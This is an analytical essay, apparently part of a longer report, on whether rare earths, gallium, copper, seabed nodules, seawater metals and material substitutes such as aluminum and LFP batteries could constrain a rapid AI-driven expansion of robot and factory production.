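A billion robots would need about 1.2 million tonnes of rare-earth metal, equivalent to 1.4 million tonnes of oxide. Even if magnet elements made up only a fifth of the world's rare-earth reserves of over 90 million tonnes, the robots would use about 8% of the reserves of those elements. China has roughly half of the world's rare-earth reserves, but Brazil has 21 million tonnes and India and Australia have more than 6 million each.

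China's dominance comes mainly from processing. It mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, but refined 91% of them and made 94% of the sintered magnets, the high-performance type used in car motors. In 2005 it made only about half of the world's sintered magnets, and Japan made nearly all the rest.

Refining is difficult because the elements are chemically so similar. Plants dissolve the mixture in acid and stir the solution with an organic liquid that absorbs some elements slightly better than others. Each pass separates them only a little, so a plant repeats it dozens or hundreds of times. Other plants then turn the purified oxides into metal, usually by passing a current through molten salt. Magnet factories melt the metal with iron and boron, grind the alloy to a fine powder, press it into shape and heat it until the grains fuse.

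These steps take place in factories, which companies could in principle build almost anywhere, whereas mines have to be where the ore is. But building the factories elsewhere is difficult because most of the equipment makers and experienced engineers are in China too.

### China's export controls and the plants outside China

In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply over the next two months, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut or temporarily stopped production. Elon Musk told investors in April that the magnet rules had also affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets wouldn't have a military use.

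Exports recovered as the government granted licenses. China exported 57,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025, which would be enough for 14 million robots.

China announced much broader controls in October 2025, covering processing equipment and five more elements, including holmium, which magnet makers had started using to replace the elements restricted in April. The new rules also required licenses for foreign-made goods if more than 0.1% of their value came from Chinese rare earths. After a trade deal with the United States, China suspended the October rules for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to January 10, 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports. The April licensing rules are still in force, according to Global Rift's newsletter article *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January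 10* (2026).

The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. The estimate is close to a worst case because it counts the full price of every car or phone that depends on a magnet and assumes that China refuses the licenses.

High prices alone would do much less damage than a refusal to sell. In 2026 the IEA found that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, yet it calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. The effect on robots would be larger but still modest. GII Korea's figures imply an average magnet price of about $50 a kilogram, or $200 per robot. If that price rose tenfold, a $30,000 robot would cost about 6% more.

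Supply outside China is growing slowly. New projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia slightly reduced China's share of refining in 2025. Magnet factories are further behind. Projects announced by early 2026 would produce magnets containing about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035, enough for roughly 15 million robots. The Canadian company Neo designed a factory in Estonia to make 2,000 tonnes of magnets a year by the end of 2026, according to Fastmarkets' *Rare earth magnet market for EVs could be worth $5bn*. At that capacity, the factory could supply half a million robots a year.

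Equipment is part of the reason, because some machines take several years to arrive. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for diffusing dysprosium into finished magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as the Chinese ones.

Money is a smaller obstacle. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that meeting magnet demand outside China without Chinese supply would take about $60 billion over a decade. That would cover only ordinary growth. An industrial explosion would need far more, but it would also have far more money to invest.

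The controls limit growth only outside China, and only while other countries lack their own plants. They could delay the first tens of millions of robots there. A delay would matter most at that stage because those robots would build the next factories. AI could probably help engineers relearn processing methods that Chinese companies keep secret, but the engineers would still have to run trials in furnaces and chemical plants.

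### Motors without rare earths

Engineers can also build motors without these magnets.

**Ferrite magnets** are mostly iron oxide, which makes them cheap and plentiful. Their field is about a third as strong as that of rare-earth magnets, so by the torque formula a motor needs roughly three times the rotor volume to produce the same torque. Some rotor designs can recover part of the loss. If the motors in a 60 kg robot weighed 15 kg, tripling their weight would make the robot 50% heavier, and it would then need stronger motors to carry itself.

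**Induction motors** have no permanent magnets. The stator's changing field drives currents in the rotor that create the rotor's own field. These currents also heat the rotor, which is a particular problem in a joint that has to hold a load while hardly moving. A related design feeds current directly into windings on the rotor. Adamas Intelligence notes that both designs need more copper.

**Reluctance motors** have a rotor of shaped steel that turns to line up with the stator's field. They are simple and tolerate heat well, but they produce less torque for their weight, and the torque tends to come in pulses that cause noise and vibration.

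**Iron nitride magnets** could in theory be at least as strong as neodymium magnets. In practice they lose their magnetization too easily, and they break down at temperatures well below those used to fuse ordinary magnet powder. They would have the smallest weight penalty if these problems were solved, but nobody makes them in quantities that would matter here.

Gears can make up for a weak motor. A motor with a third of the torque can drive a joint with the same torque and speed if it spins three times as fast through a gearbox with three times the ratio. But the higher ratio adds friction and makes the joint yield less easily when it bumps into something, so the robot is clumsier and less safe around fragile objects.

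Weight matters much less for machines bolted to the floor. Factories already run many pumps and conveyors on induction motors, and fixed robot arms could use heavier motors too. That would leave neodymium magnets for machines that have to walk or fly. Mines could supply the extra copper. Even doubling the 4–8 kg of copper in each of a billion humanoids would take only about two to four months of mine output.

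After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers cut the country's total rare-earth use by 30%. A shortage of magnets would therefore probably make robots heavier and less efficient before it stopped anyone from building them.

### Gallium and germanium

Companies obtain gallium and germanium only as by-products of mining or refining other materials. Nearly all gallium comes from refineries that turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminum. Germanium comes mainly from zinc ores and coal ash. China produces 98% of the world's low-purity gallium and refines about 60% of its germanium, according to FP Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025).

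The most that producers can supply in a year is

maximum supply = H × c × r

where H is the amount of host ore that refineries process, c is the share of it that is the by-product, and r is the share of the by-product they can recover. Bauxite contains around 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so the 450 million tonnes that companies mine each year hold about 22,500 tonnes. World gallium output is less than 1,000 tonnes. Even if refineries could recover only a tenth of the gallium, they could produce 2,250 tonnes.

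If the price of gallium rose, more alumina refineries would install the equipment to extract it, and output would rise. Once every refinery had done so, the price could keep rising without any increase in output. Producers would have to refine more bauxite to get more gallium, and they would have little reason to, because all the gallium sold in a year is worth less than 1% as much as the aluminum.

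The supply of a by-product can also fall for reasons unrelated to demand for it. Smelters usually charge mining companies a fee to process their concentrate, but the IEA reports that zinc smelting fees have turned negative, so smelters in effect pay to process it. If zinc smelters outside China closed, the germanium they could recover would be lost too.

In an industrial explosion, the ceiling on gallium and germanium supply would rise with output of their host metals, aluminum and zinc. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, primary metals' share of output grows almost twice as much as electronics' share. If aluminum and zinc kept up with other metals, gallium and germanium supply could therefore grow faster than chip production. But giving up coal would remove one source of germanium.

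Chips also need very little gallium or germanium. AI processors are silicon, although FP Analytics writes that they contain gallium arsenide. Data centers use gallium mostly in power converters and in the lasers that send data through optical fibers. Germanium goes into the fibers and, in very thin layers, into some transistors.

A power chip might have a layer of gallium nitride five micrometers thick on a silicon base. If the chip measures 10 square millimeters, the layer contains about 0.26 milligrams of gallium, so a tonne would be enough for almost four billion chips if none were wasted. A layer of pure germanium 100 nanometers thick, covering a large processor of 8 square centimeters, would weigh about 0.4 milligrams. Manufacturing wastes much of both metals, but even if it took ten times as much metal as ends up in the chip, it would use only a few milligrams per chip.

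Most of AI's demand for minerals comes from uses other than chips. *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity will be tighter constraints than chips. FP Analytics cites an IEA estimate that data centers could add up to 11% to gallium demand by 2030, an increase well within what more alumina refineries could supply.

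For now, politics limits the supply of gallium and germanium more than geology does. China banned their export to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban a year later. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until January 27, 2027, while general licensing rules and a ban on military use remain. In 2026 gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. Chipmakers can easily afford such prices, since the gallium in that power chip would cost about a twentieth of a cent even at $2,000 a kilogram.

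## Seabed nodules, seawater and other untapped metal sources

All the metal supplies covered so far come from mines on land. Metal also lies on the seabed, in seawater, in old mine waste and in ordinary rock. These sources could raise a stock limit if they hold enough metal, or a flow limit if companies can start extracting metal from them faster than they can open new mines.

### What lies on the Pacific seabed

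Polymetallic nodules are lumps of manganese and iron oxides, mostly a few centimeters across, that lie on the deep ocean floor. They grow in layers around a hard object such as a shark's tooth, and the oxides take up nickel, copper and cobalt from the surrounding water. The slowest-growing layers thicken by a few millimeters every million years.

The largest known nodule field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, which covers about 6 million square kilometers of the Pacific. *Deep-ocean polymetallic nodules as a resource for critical materials* (Hein, Koschinsky and Kuhn, 2020) estimates that it holds 21 billion dry tonnes of nodules. They average 28% manganese, 1.3% nickel, 0.2% cobalt and 1.1% copper, about twice the copper content of typical land ore.

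The table shows how long land deposits would last on the test path and how much time the nodules would add. Each extra year is one extra doubling.

| Metal | In the nodules (million tonnes) | On land (million tonnes) | Land deposits last (years) | Nodules add (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 274 | 350 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Copper | 226 | 5,000 | 7.2 | under 0.1 |
| Cobalt | 44 | 13 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
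| Manganese | 5,992 | 5,200 | 7.5 | 1.1 |

The gains for cobalt and manganese are probably too high, because their land figures cover only the "reserve base", an older category that includes some deposits too poor to mine profitably but leaves out many that count as resources.

Companies also couldn't collect every nodule. Hein, Koschinsky and Kuhn expect the first mines to cover perhaps 15–20% of each contract area, because elsewhere the nodules are too sparse or the seabed is too rough. If companies could recover only a fifth of the nickel, it would add about two and a half months.

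The nodules would matter much more in an ordinary economy. *Growing nickel supply from the tropics threatens priority conservation areas* calculates that the nodules could supply 21–28% of the nickel the world would need if governments kept their climate pledges.

Undersea mountains also have metal-rich crusts. *Deep-ocean polymetallic nodules and cobalt-rich ferromanganese crusts in the global ocean* (Hein and Mizell, 2022) puts the main Pacific deposits at 7.5 billion tonnes. The International Seabed Authority (2022), which regulates mining in international waters, gives their cobalt content as 50 million tonnes. That would add most of another year, but machines would have to cut the crusts off solid rock.

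### How collection works, and what the trials achieved

A tracked vehicle drives across the seabed and uses jets of water to lift the nodules and the top layer of mud. It washes off the mud and sends the nodules up a riser pipe to a ship, which transfers them to bulk carriers.

Several consortia tested such equipment in the 1970s, but most gave up by the early 1980s because metal prices were low. In the largest trial so far, in late 2022, Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, worked with the offshore contractor Allseas at a depth of about 4.3 km. *NORI Test Mining* (McLachlan, 2024) reports that they collected about 4,500 wet tonnes of nodules and brought more than 3,000 to the surface. Offshore Engineer's *TMC's NORI, Allseas Lift 3,000t of Seabed Nodules from Pacific Ocean* gives a sustained rate of 86.4 tonnes an hour, or about 35 hours to lift 3,000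 tonnes. Those nodules held at most about 40 tonnes of nickel, an amount that mines on land produce in five minutes.

Hein, Koschinsky and Kuhn say a full-scale riser would have to lift 300–500 tonnes of nodules an hour. At 400 tonnes an hour without stopping, one system would bring up about 46,000 tonnes of nickel and 37,000 tonnes of copper a year. Doubling world nickel output would take about 85 such systems, and doubling copper output would take about 600. More would be needed in practice, because these estimates ignore downtime, water in the nodules and losses in processing.

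Collection systems might still multiply faster than mines. Operators don't have to remove waste rock or build a road to the site, and they can move the ship once it has cleared an area. Shipyards could build the same design hundreds of times, whereas each mine has to suit its own deposit.

Processing would be harder to expand. The metals are spread too finely through a nodule for flotation to separate them, so plants have to melt or dissolve the whole nodule. Doubling nickel output would mean processing 300 million tonnes of nodules a year, which would also contain 85 million tonnes of manganese, more than four times current world production.

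At 2025 prices, a tonne of dry nodules holds about $300 worth of nickel and copper, compared with less than $50 worth of copper in a tonne of 0.5% ore, though skeptics object that the nodules are mostly a cheap metal. Commercial deep-sea mining hasn't begun, according to *Mineral resources*, a chapter by Carrera, Daniel and colleagues in a United Nations ocean assessment, so it is unknown whether the nickel and copper would cover the cost of lifting and smelting the nodules.

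### Damage to life on the seabed

Collectors remove the nodules and disturb the mud where most of the animals live. *Impacts of an industrial deep-sea mining trial on macrofaunal biodiversity* (Stewart, Wiklund and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of the 2022 trial on worms, crustaceans and other small animals, using 80 mud samples collected from two years before the trial to two months after it.

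Inside the vehicle's tracks, the density of animals fell by 37% and the number of species per sample by 32%. Where only stirred-up mud had settled, the number of animals didn't fall, but a few species became more dominant. Density at the trial site had already roughly halved from natural causes in the two years before mining began. But there is good evidence that mining caused the later fall, because density didn't fall over the same months at two undisturbed sites.

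Two months is too short to measure how seabed life recovers from mining. *Biological responses to disturbance from simulated deep-sea polymetallic nodule mining* combines data from 11 earlier tests and finds that mobile and very small animals often begin to recover within a year, but that very few groups of animals had returned to normal after two decades. Sponges and corals that grow on the nodules are the least likely to recover, because new nodules would take millions of years to form.

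The trial was also tiny. The vehicle was 6 meters wide and drove about 80 kilometers, so it disturbed around half a square kilometer. *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track* puts the area a single commercial operation would mine at roughly 400 square kilometers a year. If each square meter held 10 kg of nodules, doubling world nickel output would mean clearing about 30,000 square kilometers a year, roughly the area of Belgium. Animals can recolonize a narrow track from the seabed beside it, but reaching the middle of a cleared area this large would be much harder.

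Supporters of seabed mining reply that mining on land destroys forests and displaces villages. *Growing nickel supply from the tropics threatens priority conservation areas* finds that the main exploration areas in the Pacific are farther from priority conservation areas than several major nickel deposits on land are. But scientists have not yet described an estimated 90% of the small animal species collected in the zone, so maps of conservation priorities could easily miss important places.

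### Who can permit seabed mining?

The Clarion-Clipperton Zone is in international waters. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority to mine there. So far the Authority has issued contracts only for exploration. Its annual session ended in July 2026 without agreement on mining rules, and more than 45 countries now support a moratorium, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

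The United States never joined the convention and claims the right to issue permits under its own 1980 law. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began letting companies apply for an exploration license and a mining permit together. The Metals Company applied for 65,000 square kilometers the next day, as The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports. In May NOAA ruled that the application met the legal requirements, but it still had to complete an environmental impact statement, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

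A US permit wouldn't end the dispute. Opponents could sue in American courts, and companies could face legal trouble in countries that recognize only the Authority's permits. The Authority is also investigating whether two of The Metals Company's subsidiaries have broken their exploration contracts, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026).

The US government has more legal freedom in its own waters. In November 2026 it awarded its first deep-sea exploration leases to a company that had bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, according to *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026).

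### Why seawater is a poor source of copper

Seawater contains nearly every metal, and companies have already extracted magnesium from it on a large scale. Dow Chemical did so in Texas from 1941 to 1998. It added lime to make magnesium hydroxide settle out, turned this into magnesium chloride with acid, and extracted the metal by electrolysis. Each liter of seawater holds about 1.3 grams of magnesium, so a tonne of the metal takes only about 770 cubic meters of water.

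Other metals are far more dilute. The least energy that any process could use to separate a dissolved metal from seawater is roughly

minimum energy per mole = RT × ln(1/x)

where R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and x is the metal's share of all the particles in the water. Halving the concentration raises this minimum only slightly, because it depends on a logarithm. But halving the concentration doubles the amount of water to be pumped. The pumping energy is

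pumping energy per tonne = d × g × h / c

where d is the density of seawater, g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the height to which pumps raise the water and c is the concentration of the metal in tonnes per cubic meter. The table assumes perfect pumps, complete recovery and a height of 10 meters, to cover both lifting the water and pushing it through an absorbent.

| Metal | Concentration per liter | Water per tonne of metal | Minimum separation energy (gigajoules per tonne) | Pumping energy (gigajoules per tonne) |
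|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 1.3 grams | 770 cubic meters | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| Lithium | 0.18 milligrams | 5.6 million cubic meters | 5 | 560 |
| Copper | 0.25 micrograms | 4 cubic kilometers | 0.9 | 400,000 |

Producing a tonne of copper from 0.5% ore takes 53 gigajoules. Pumping enough seawater to extract a tonne would take more than 7,000 times as much energy, even though separating the copper from the water would in theory take much less than 53 gigajoules. Matching today's mine output would take about 290 TW of pumping power, 15 times the world's primary energy use. The ocean also holds only about 330 million tonnes of copper, a third of the reserves on land.

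Instead of pumping seawater, engineers could hang absorbent nets in ocean currents, as researchers have tried for uranium. In a current of 10 centimeters a second, a square kilometer of net that caught every copper ion would collect about 800 tonnes of copper a year. Matching mine output would take 29,000 square kilometers of such net.

Lithium is more promising. Pumping enough seawater to supply today's lithium output would take about 5 gigawatts, roughly 0.1% of the world's average electrical power. The ocean holds about 240 billion tonnes of lithium, enough for 11 more doublings than resources on land allow. The harder problem is finding an absorbent that separates lithium from water containing about 7,000 times as much magnesium.

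### Brines, mine waste, deep ore and ordinary rock

**Brines.** Some salt lakes and underground brines contain more than a thousand times as much lithium per liter as seawater, so pumping costs little. Companies already produce lithium from them, often by leaving the brine to evaporate in ponds for a year or more. Absorbents could speed up production, but resource estimates already include much of this lithium. The Red Sea also has pools of metal-rich brine, and Carrera and colleagues describe the zinc-rich deposits beneath them as the largest known of their kind in the sea.

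**Tailings.** If past mills recovered 80–90% of the copper in their ore, the 800 million tonnes mined so far left roughly 90–200 million tonnes behind in waste. On the test path, that would add about two weeks of supply. This material is already dug up and ground, which saves much of the energy needed to extract copper. But a modern mill that recovers 90% of the copper from 0.5% ore leaves tailings with only about 0.05% copper, mostly in grains that flotation failed to catch, though older tailings are often richer.

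**Deep deposits.** Estimates of undiscovered copper mostly cover the top kilometer of rock, but some gold mines in South Africa reach nearly four kilometers. If each deeper kilometer held as much copper as the first, mining to four kilometers would raise the total from 5 billion tonnes to 20 billion and add two years on the test path. Lifting ore containing 0.5% copper from that depth would take only about 9 gigajoules per tonne of copper. The main difficulties are finding the ore, sinking the shafts and cooling the tunnels.

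**Ordinary rock.** The Earth's crust is about 8% aluminum, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites a USGS description of the aluminum in clays and other common materials as "essentially inexhaustible". Copper makes up only about 0.006% of the crust, and most of it lies below the mineralogical barrier, where extraction takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as it does from ore. Producing copper this way at today's rate would take 4 to 40 TW. Recovering copper as a by-product of aluminum wouldn't help much, because if all of today's aluminum came from average rock, that rock would contain about 55,000 tonnes of copper, 0.2% of what mines produce.

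### Which sources could help, and how soon?

The table ranks the sources by how many doublings they would add to the land deposits. The starting times are rough guesses at when each source could supply a useful amount after full automation, if governments allowed it.

| Source | Doublings added | Possible start (years) | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium from seawater | No practical limit | 1–2 | Few uses need so much magnesium |
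| Aluminum from clay and ordinary rock | No practical limit | 2–4 | Energy and new refineries |
| Copper from ordinary rock (top kilometer of land) | About 12 | Perhaps never | Energy |
| Lithium from seawater | About 11 | 3–5 | Unproven absorbents |
| Cobalt, manganese and nickel from nodules | 2.1, 1.1 and 0.8 | 2–4 | Processing, law and ecological damage |
| Copper from deep deposits | Up to 2 | 3–6 | Exploration and shafts |
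| Copper from seawater | 0.1 | Perhaps never | Pumping |
| Copper from nodules | Under 0.1 | 2–4 | Too little copper |
| Copper from tailings | Under 0.1 | Under 1 | Low grades and poor recovery |

The largest untapped sources either supply metals that are unlikely to run short or require enormous amounts of energy to exploit. Seabed nodules would be most useful for nickel and cobalt, especially if shipyards could build collection systems faster than miners could open pits on land.

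None of these sources is likely to prevent the copper shortage in the first two or three years. Tailings could supply copper soonest, but after 2.3 years the priority uses of copper would need 11 million tonnes a year more than mines now supply. If old tailings averaged 0.3% copper and plants recovered half of it, producing that much would take over 7 billion tonnes of tailings a year. The world's copper mills now process about 4.6 billion tonnes of ore a year, so milling capacity would have to more than double.

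## Replacing scarce materials: aluminum wiring, battery chemistry and silver in solar cells

The early copper shortage would be less serious if manufacturers could build the same machines with less copper. They have often replaced a scarce material with a more plentiful one, though usually over many years and with some loss of performance.

*Material Substitution* (Tilton, 1984) found that in American industries that used tin, new technology was often as important in saving the metal as replacing it with another. Between 1950 and 1977, new technology cut the tin in an average tinplate drinks can by 93%. But companies also use more of a material when doing so saves something more expensive. Electronics manufacturers switched from hand soldering to automated production with printed circuit boards because it saved labor, even though it used more solder. If robots made labor nearly free, manufacturers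 could afford extra work to save metal.

### Aluminum for copper

For the same cross-section, aluminum has 61% of copper's electrical conductivity, but it has less than a third of copper's density. The weight of aluminum needed to replace a given weight of copper is therefore

weight ratio = (1 / 0.61) × (2.7 / 9.0) = 0.49

where 2.7 and 9.0 are the densities in tonnes per cubic meter. An aluminum wire needs about 1.6 times the area of a copper one but weighs half as much.

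Aluminum suits overhead power lines because extra thickness matters little in open air and lighter wire puts less load on the towers. Power companies have used aluminum lines since the early twentieth century, usually with a steel core for strength. Thickness matters more inside a machine. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that motors and transformers with aluminum windings are about 1.3 times as large and heavy for the same output. The extra size and weight would be less of a problem in most factories than in walking robots.

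American builders began using aluminum for ordinary house wiring in the mid-1960s, when copper was expensive, and by the early 1970s they had installed it in about two million homes. The wire itself carried the current well enough. The trouble came where it met the screws of outlets and switches. Aluminum slowly gives way under pressure, and it expands more than brass or steel when it warms, so connections worked loose. Oxide also formed on the exposed aluminum, and aluminum oxide is an insulator. The heat released at a connection is

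heat = I² × R

where I is the current and R is the resistance. At 15 amps, a bad connection with a resistance of 0.1 ohms gives off about 22 watts inside a small box in the wall. The heat damages the connection further, and some connections started fires. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission found that homes with the early aluminum wire were 55 times as likely as copper-wired homes to have a connection reach fire-hazard conditions.

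Manufacturers solved the problem with new aluminum alloys that deformed less under pressure and terminals designed to hold them. By then, builders had lost confidence in aluminum wiring, and copper is still standard for small household circuits. Aluminum remains common in the larger cables that bring power into a house. In houses that already have aluminum circuits, electricians can crimp a short piece of copper wire onto the end of each aluminum wire.

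Binder argues that aluminum limits how much copper scarcity can matter, because most electrical uses could switch to it if copper became expensive enough. The quantities support this. After 2.3 years, the priority uses would be short of 11 million tonnes of copper a year. If all of that copper were for wires and windings, about 5.4 million tonnes of aluminum a year could replace it, or 7% of what smelters made in 2025. Manufacturers could divert that aluminum from drinks cans and window frames. New smelters could also produce it, using about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, or 0.3% of the world's electricity in total.

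If all of today's aluminum went into electrical equipment, it could substitute for about 150 million tonnes of copper. Together with today's copper mines, that would cover the priority uses on the test path for a little over four and a half years, instead of 21 months. This is an upper limit, because an industrial explosion would need aluminum for other things and some machines need copper's compactness. But covering the third-year shortage looks feasible if manufacturers have already redesigned their cables, transformers and motors.

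### The Manhattan Project's silver

In 1942 the US Army needed huge electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but the war had made copper scarce. The Treasury had plenty of silver in its vaults and agreed in August to lend it. Contractors melted the bars, rolled the silver into strips and wound the strips into magnet coils. The first full set of magnets was running in November 1943, about 15 months after the request. It soon failed because contamination in the cooling oil caused short circuits, a problem unrelated to the silver.

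The switch was quick because silver conducts slightly better than copper, so engineers hardly had to change the design. The silver was also already in storage, and the Treasury lent it free of charge. The Treasury got the last of it back in 1970.

The loan came to about 13,000 tonnes of silver. Today's mines produce that much copper in five hours. Governments and investors still hold large stocks of silver, and AI companies could in principle use them for a few urgent projects. But mines produce only about 25,000 tonnes of silver a year, which is far too little to replace copper in general.

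### Batteries without cobalt, nickel or lithium

Nearly every electric-car battery once had cobalt in its cathode (the positive electrode). Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cathodes need neither cobalt nor nickel. Researchers at the University of Texas described the material in 1997, but most carmakers avoided it for years because an LFP cell stores about 170 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with around 250 for a nickel-based cell.

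Around 2020, Chinese companies began fitting LFP cells directly into the battery case, without the separate modules that used to hold them. The space this saved made up for much of the lost range. According to the IEA, LFP's share of electric-car battery capacity rose from less than a fifth in 2020 to nearly half in 2024, when LFP batteries cost almost 30% less per kilowatt-hour than nickel-based ones. In Europe and the United States the share was only about a tenth. Patents had discouraged production outside China until 2022, and nearly all the factories were Chinese.

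*Ending the Age of Resource Scarcity Part 1*, by RethinkX, a think tank that promotes clean energy, cites lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries as a reason not to expect cobalt and nickel shortages to hold back electrification. Evidence since then supports this for car batteries. But LFP batteries still need lithium, and they add to demand for phosphorus. A terawatt-hour of LFP cells contains roughly 400,000 tonnes of phosphorus, a little over 1% of what the world mines in a year.

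Sodium-ion cells replace the lithium as well. They also save about 600 tonnes of copper per gigawatt-hour, because manufacturers can use aluminum foil for both electrodes, whereas lithium-ion cells need copper foil for one. CATL, the world's largest battery maker, claims 175 watt-hours per kilogram for its latest sodium-ion cells, about as much as LFP, though many other sodium-ion cells store less.

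Price has been the main obstacle to sodium-ion cells so far. An LFP cell takes about 0.6 kg of lithium carbonate per kilowatt-hour of storage. That amount cost $40 at the 2022 peak of about $67,000 a tonne, but only $6 at $10,000 a tonne, roughly the 2025 price in China, so replacing it with sodium saved very little. In 2025 sodium-ion cells still cost slightly more than LFP cells. Natron, an American company that had planned a $1.4 billion sodium-ion factory, closed that September.

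Industry estimates put sodium-ion shipments in 2025 at around 9 gigawatt-hours, less than half a percent of lithium-ion shipments. CATL planned to begin mass production of sodium-ion cells at the end of that year. Even if output doubled every year, sodium-ion would take eight years to reach the present scale of lithium-ion. A sustained lithium shortage would speed up this growth, since battery makers can convert many of their existing production lines to sodium-ion.

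### Copper for silver in solar cells

A solar cell needs fine metal lines on its surface to collect the current. Manufacturers usually print them in silver paste and then fire the cell at several hundred degrees. The cells use about 10 milligrams of silver per watt of peak capacity, and in 2024 the solar industry used roughly 6,000 tonnes, equal to about a quarter of that year's mine production.

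Silver averaged less than $30 an ounce that year, so the silver in a panel cost about 1 cent per watt. In January 2026 the price passed $100 an ounce, then fell by more than a quarter in a single day. At $100, the silver costs over 3 cents per watt, while panels often sell for around 10 cents per watt. The copper needed to replace it would cost about a hundredth of a cent per watt.

Copper is harder to use because it oxidizes when fired in air. It can also spread into the silicon, where it traps the charges the cell is meant to collect. Some manufacturers plate copper on at low temperature, over a thin layer of nickel that keeps it out of the silicon. Others print a thin silver layer first and put copper paste on top, or use copper particles coated with silver. The Chinese company Aiko has sold panels with silver-free cells since about 2023. Longi, one of the largest panel makers, announced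 in January 2026 that it would start mass production with metals cheaper than silver in the second quarter.

The solar industry would have to replace silver with copper early in an industrial explosion. Most silver is a by-product of mining lead, zinc, copper or gold, so its supply mainly follows theirs. If panel production doubled every year with today's cells and silver output stayed constant, within two years solar panels would use all the silver that mines produce. Replacing it would take very little copper, about 10,000 tonnes for the contacts in a terawatt of panels, compared with 2.2 million tonnes for the wiring and other equipment in the same solar farms.

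### Can common materials replace every scarce metal?

In *Age of substitutability* (1976), Goeller and Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued that a society with enough cheap energy could live almost entirely on materials that would never run out, such as iron, aluminum, magnesium, glass and cement. As a test case, they looked for a replacement for mercury in each of its uses. Manufacturers have since removed mercury from most batteries, thermometers and lamps, though more because it is poisonous than scarce.

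*Resource and Energy Substitution* (Long and Schipper, 1977) cites Goeller and Weinberg's estimates that world resources of the most heavily used elements are a million to a billion times yearly consumption. On the test path, those resources would last between 19 and 29 years. Most of the estimates were 10 to 10,000 times larger than another expert's, so they may be far too high. If they are 10,000 times too high, the supply would run out about 13 years sooner.

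Graedel, Harper and colleagues (2013), in *On the materials basis of modern society*, assessed how easily 62 metals could be replaced. They identified the uses that made up at least 80% of each metal's consumption, then searched the literature and interviewed specialists to find the best substitute for each use and rate its performance. No metal had excellent substitutes for all its major uses, and a dozen had inadequate substitutes or none for their main uses. Copper, chromium, manganese and lead all lacked good substitutes.

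Tungsten could be a particular problem for an industrial explosion. Half of it goes into hard carbides for tools that cut metal or drill rock. Graedel and colleagues rated the best replacement, boron nitride, only adequate, the second-lowest of four grades. In Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery's share of output rises 16-fold, so demand for cutting tools could grow faster than the economy.

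The survey is weaker evidence against Goeller and Weinberg than it seems. It measures how well a substitute performs, so a bulkier aluminum motor counts as a loss even where a factory has room for it. It also rates the substitutes known at the time, before LFP batteries had displaced much cobalt. The lack of a substitute also matters less for a metal as plentiful as manganese.

Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, objects that nothing can replace phosphorus, which every living thing needs. Goeller and Weinberg had already listed phosphorus as an exception, along with fossil fuels and a few trace elements that crops need. Phosphorus mainly limits how many people can be fed, and robots don't need food, so fertilizer demand needn't double when output does.

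Ayres also calculates that extracting lead from ordinary rock would take about 400,000 gigajoules a tonne, 40,000 times as much as extracting it from today's ore. Producing lead this way at the current mining rate would take nearly three times the world's primary energy use. But Goeller and Weinberg wanted to use common metals instead of mining ordinary rock for scarce ones.

Economists describe how easily companies can replace a material by its elasticity of substitution, written σ. If the material's price rises by 1% relative to other inputs, companies increase their use of the other inputs, relative to that material, by σ%. Suppose the yearly supply of copper stays fixed while every other input becomes unlimited. In the standard model with a constant σ below 1, output can't exceed

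maximum output = today's output × (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is copper's share of total spending. At the 2025 price, mined copper costs about $220 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of world output.

| Elasticity (σ) | Maximum output (multiple of today's) | When the test path reaches it (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 9 |
| 1 or more | No limit | Never |

Ayres complains that models like this contain no real materials with physical properties, and treating σ as constant is a simplification. Still, the table shows why optimists and pessimists can disagree so much about the same metal. Elasticity is usually lower over one year than over ten, because companies need time to redesign their products. An economy that doubles every year would therefore run into shortages while substitution was still difficult.

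### What sets the speed?

Long and Schipper estimate that major substitutions take 25 to 30 years. About half of that is research and development, and the rest is the time the new method then takes to reach 50% of an industry's output. LFP batteries fit this pattern well, as they took 27 years to go from publication to nearly half the electric-car market. On the test path, output would grow more than 30-million-fold in 25 years.

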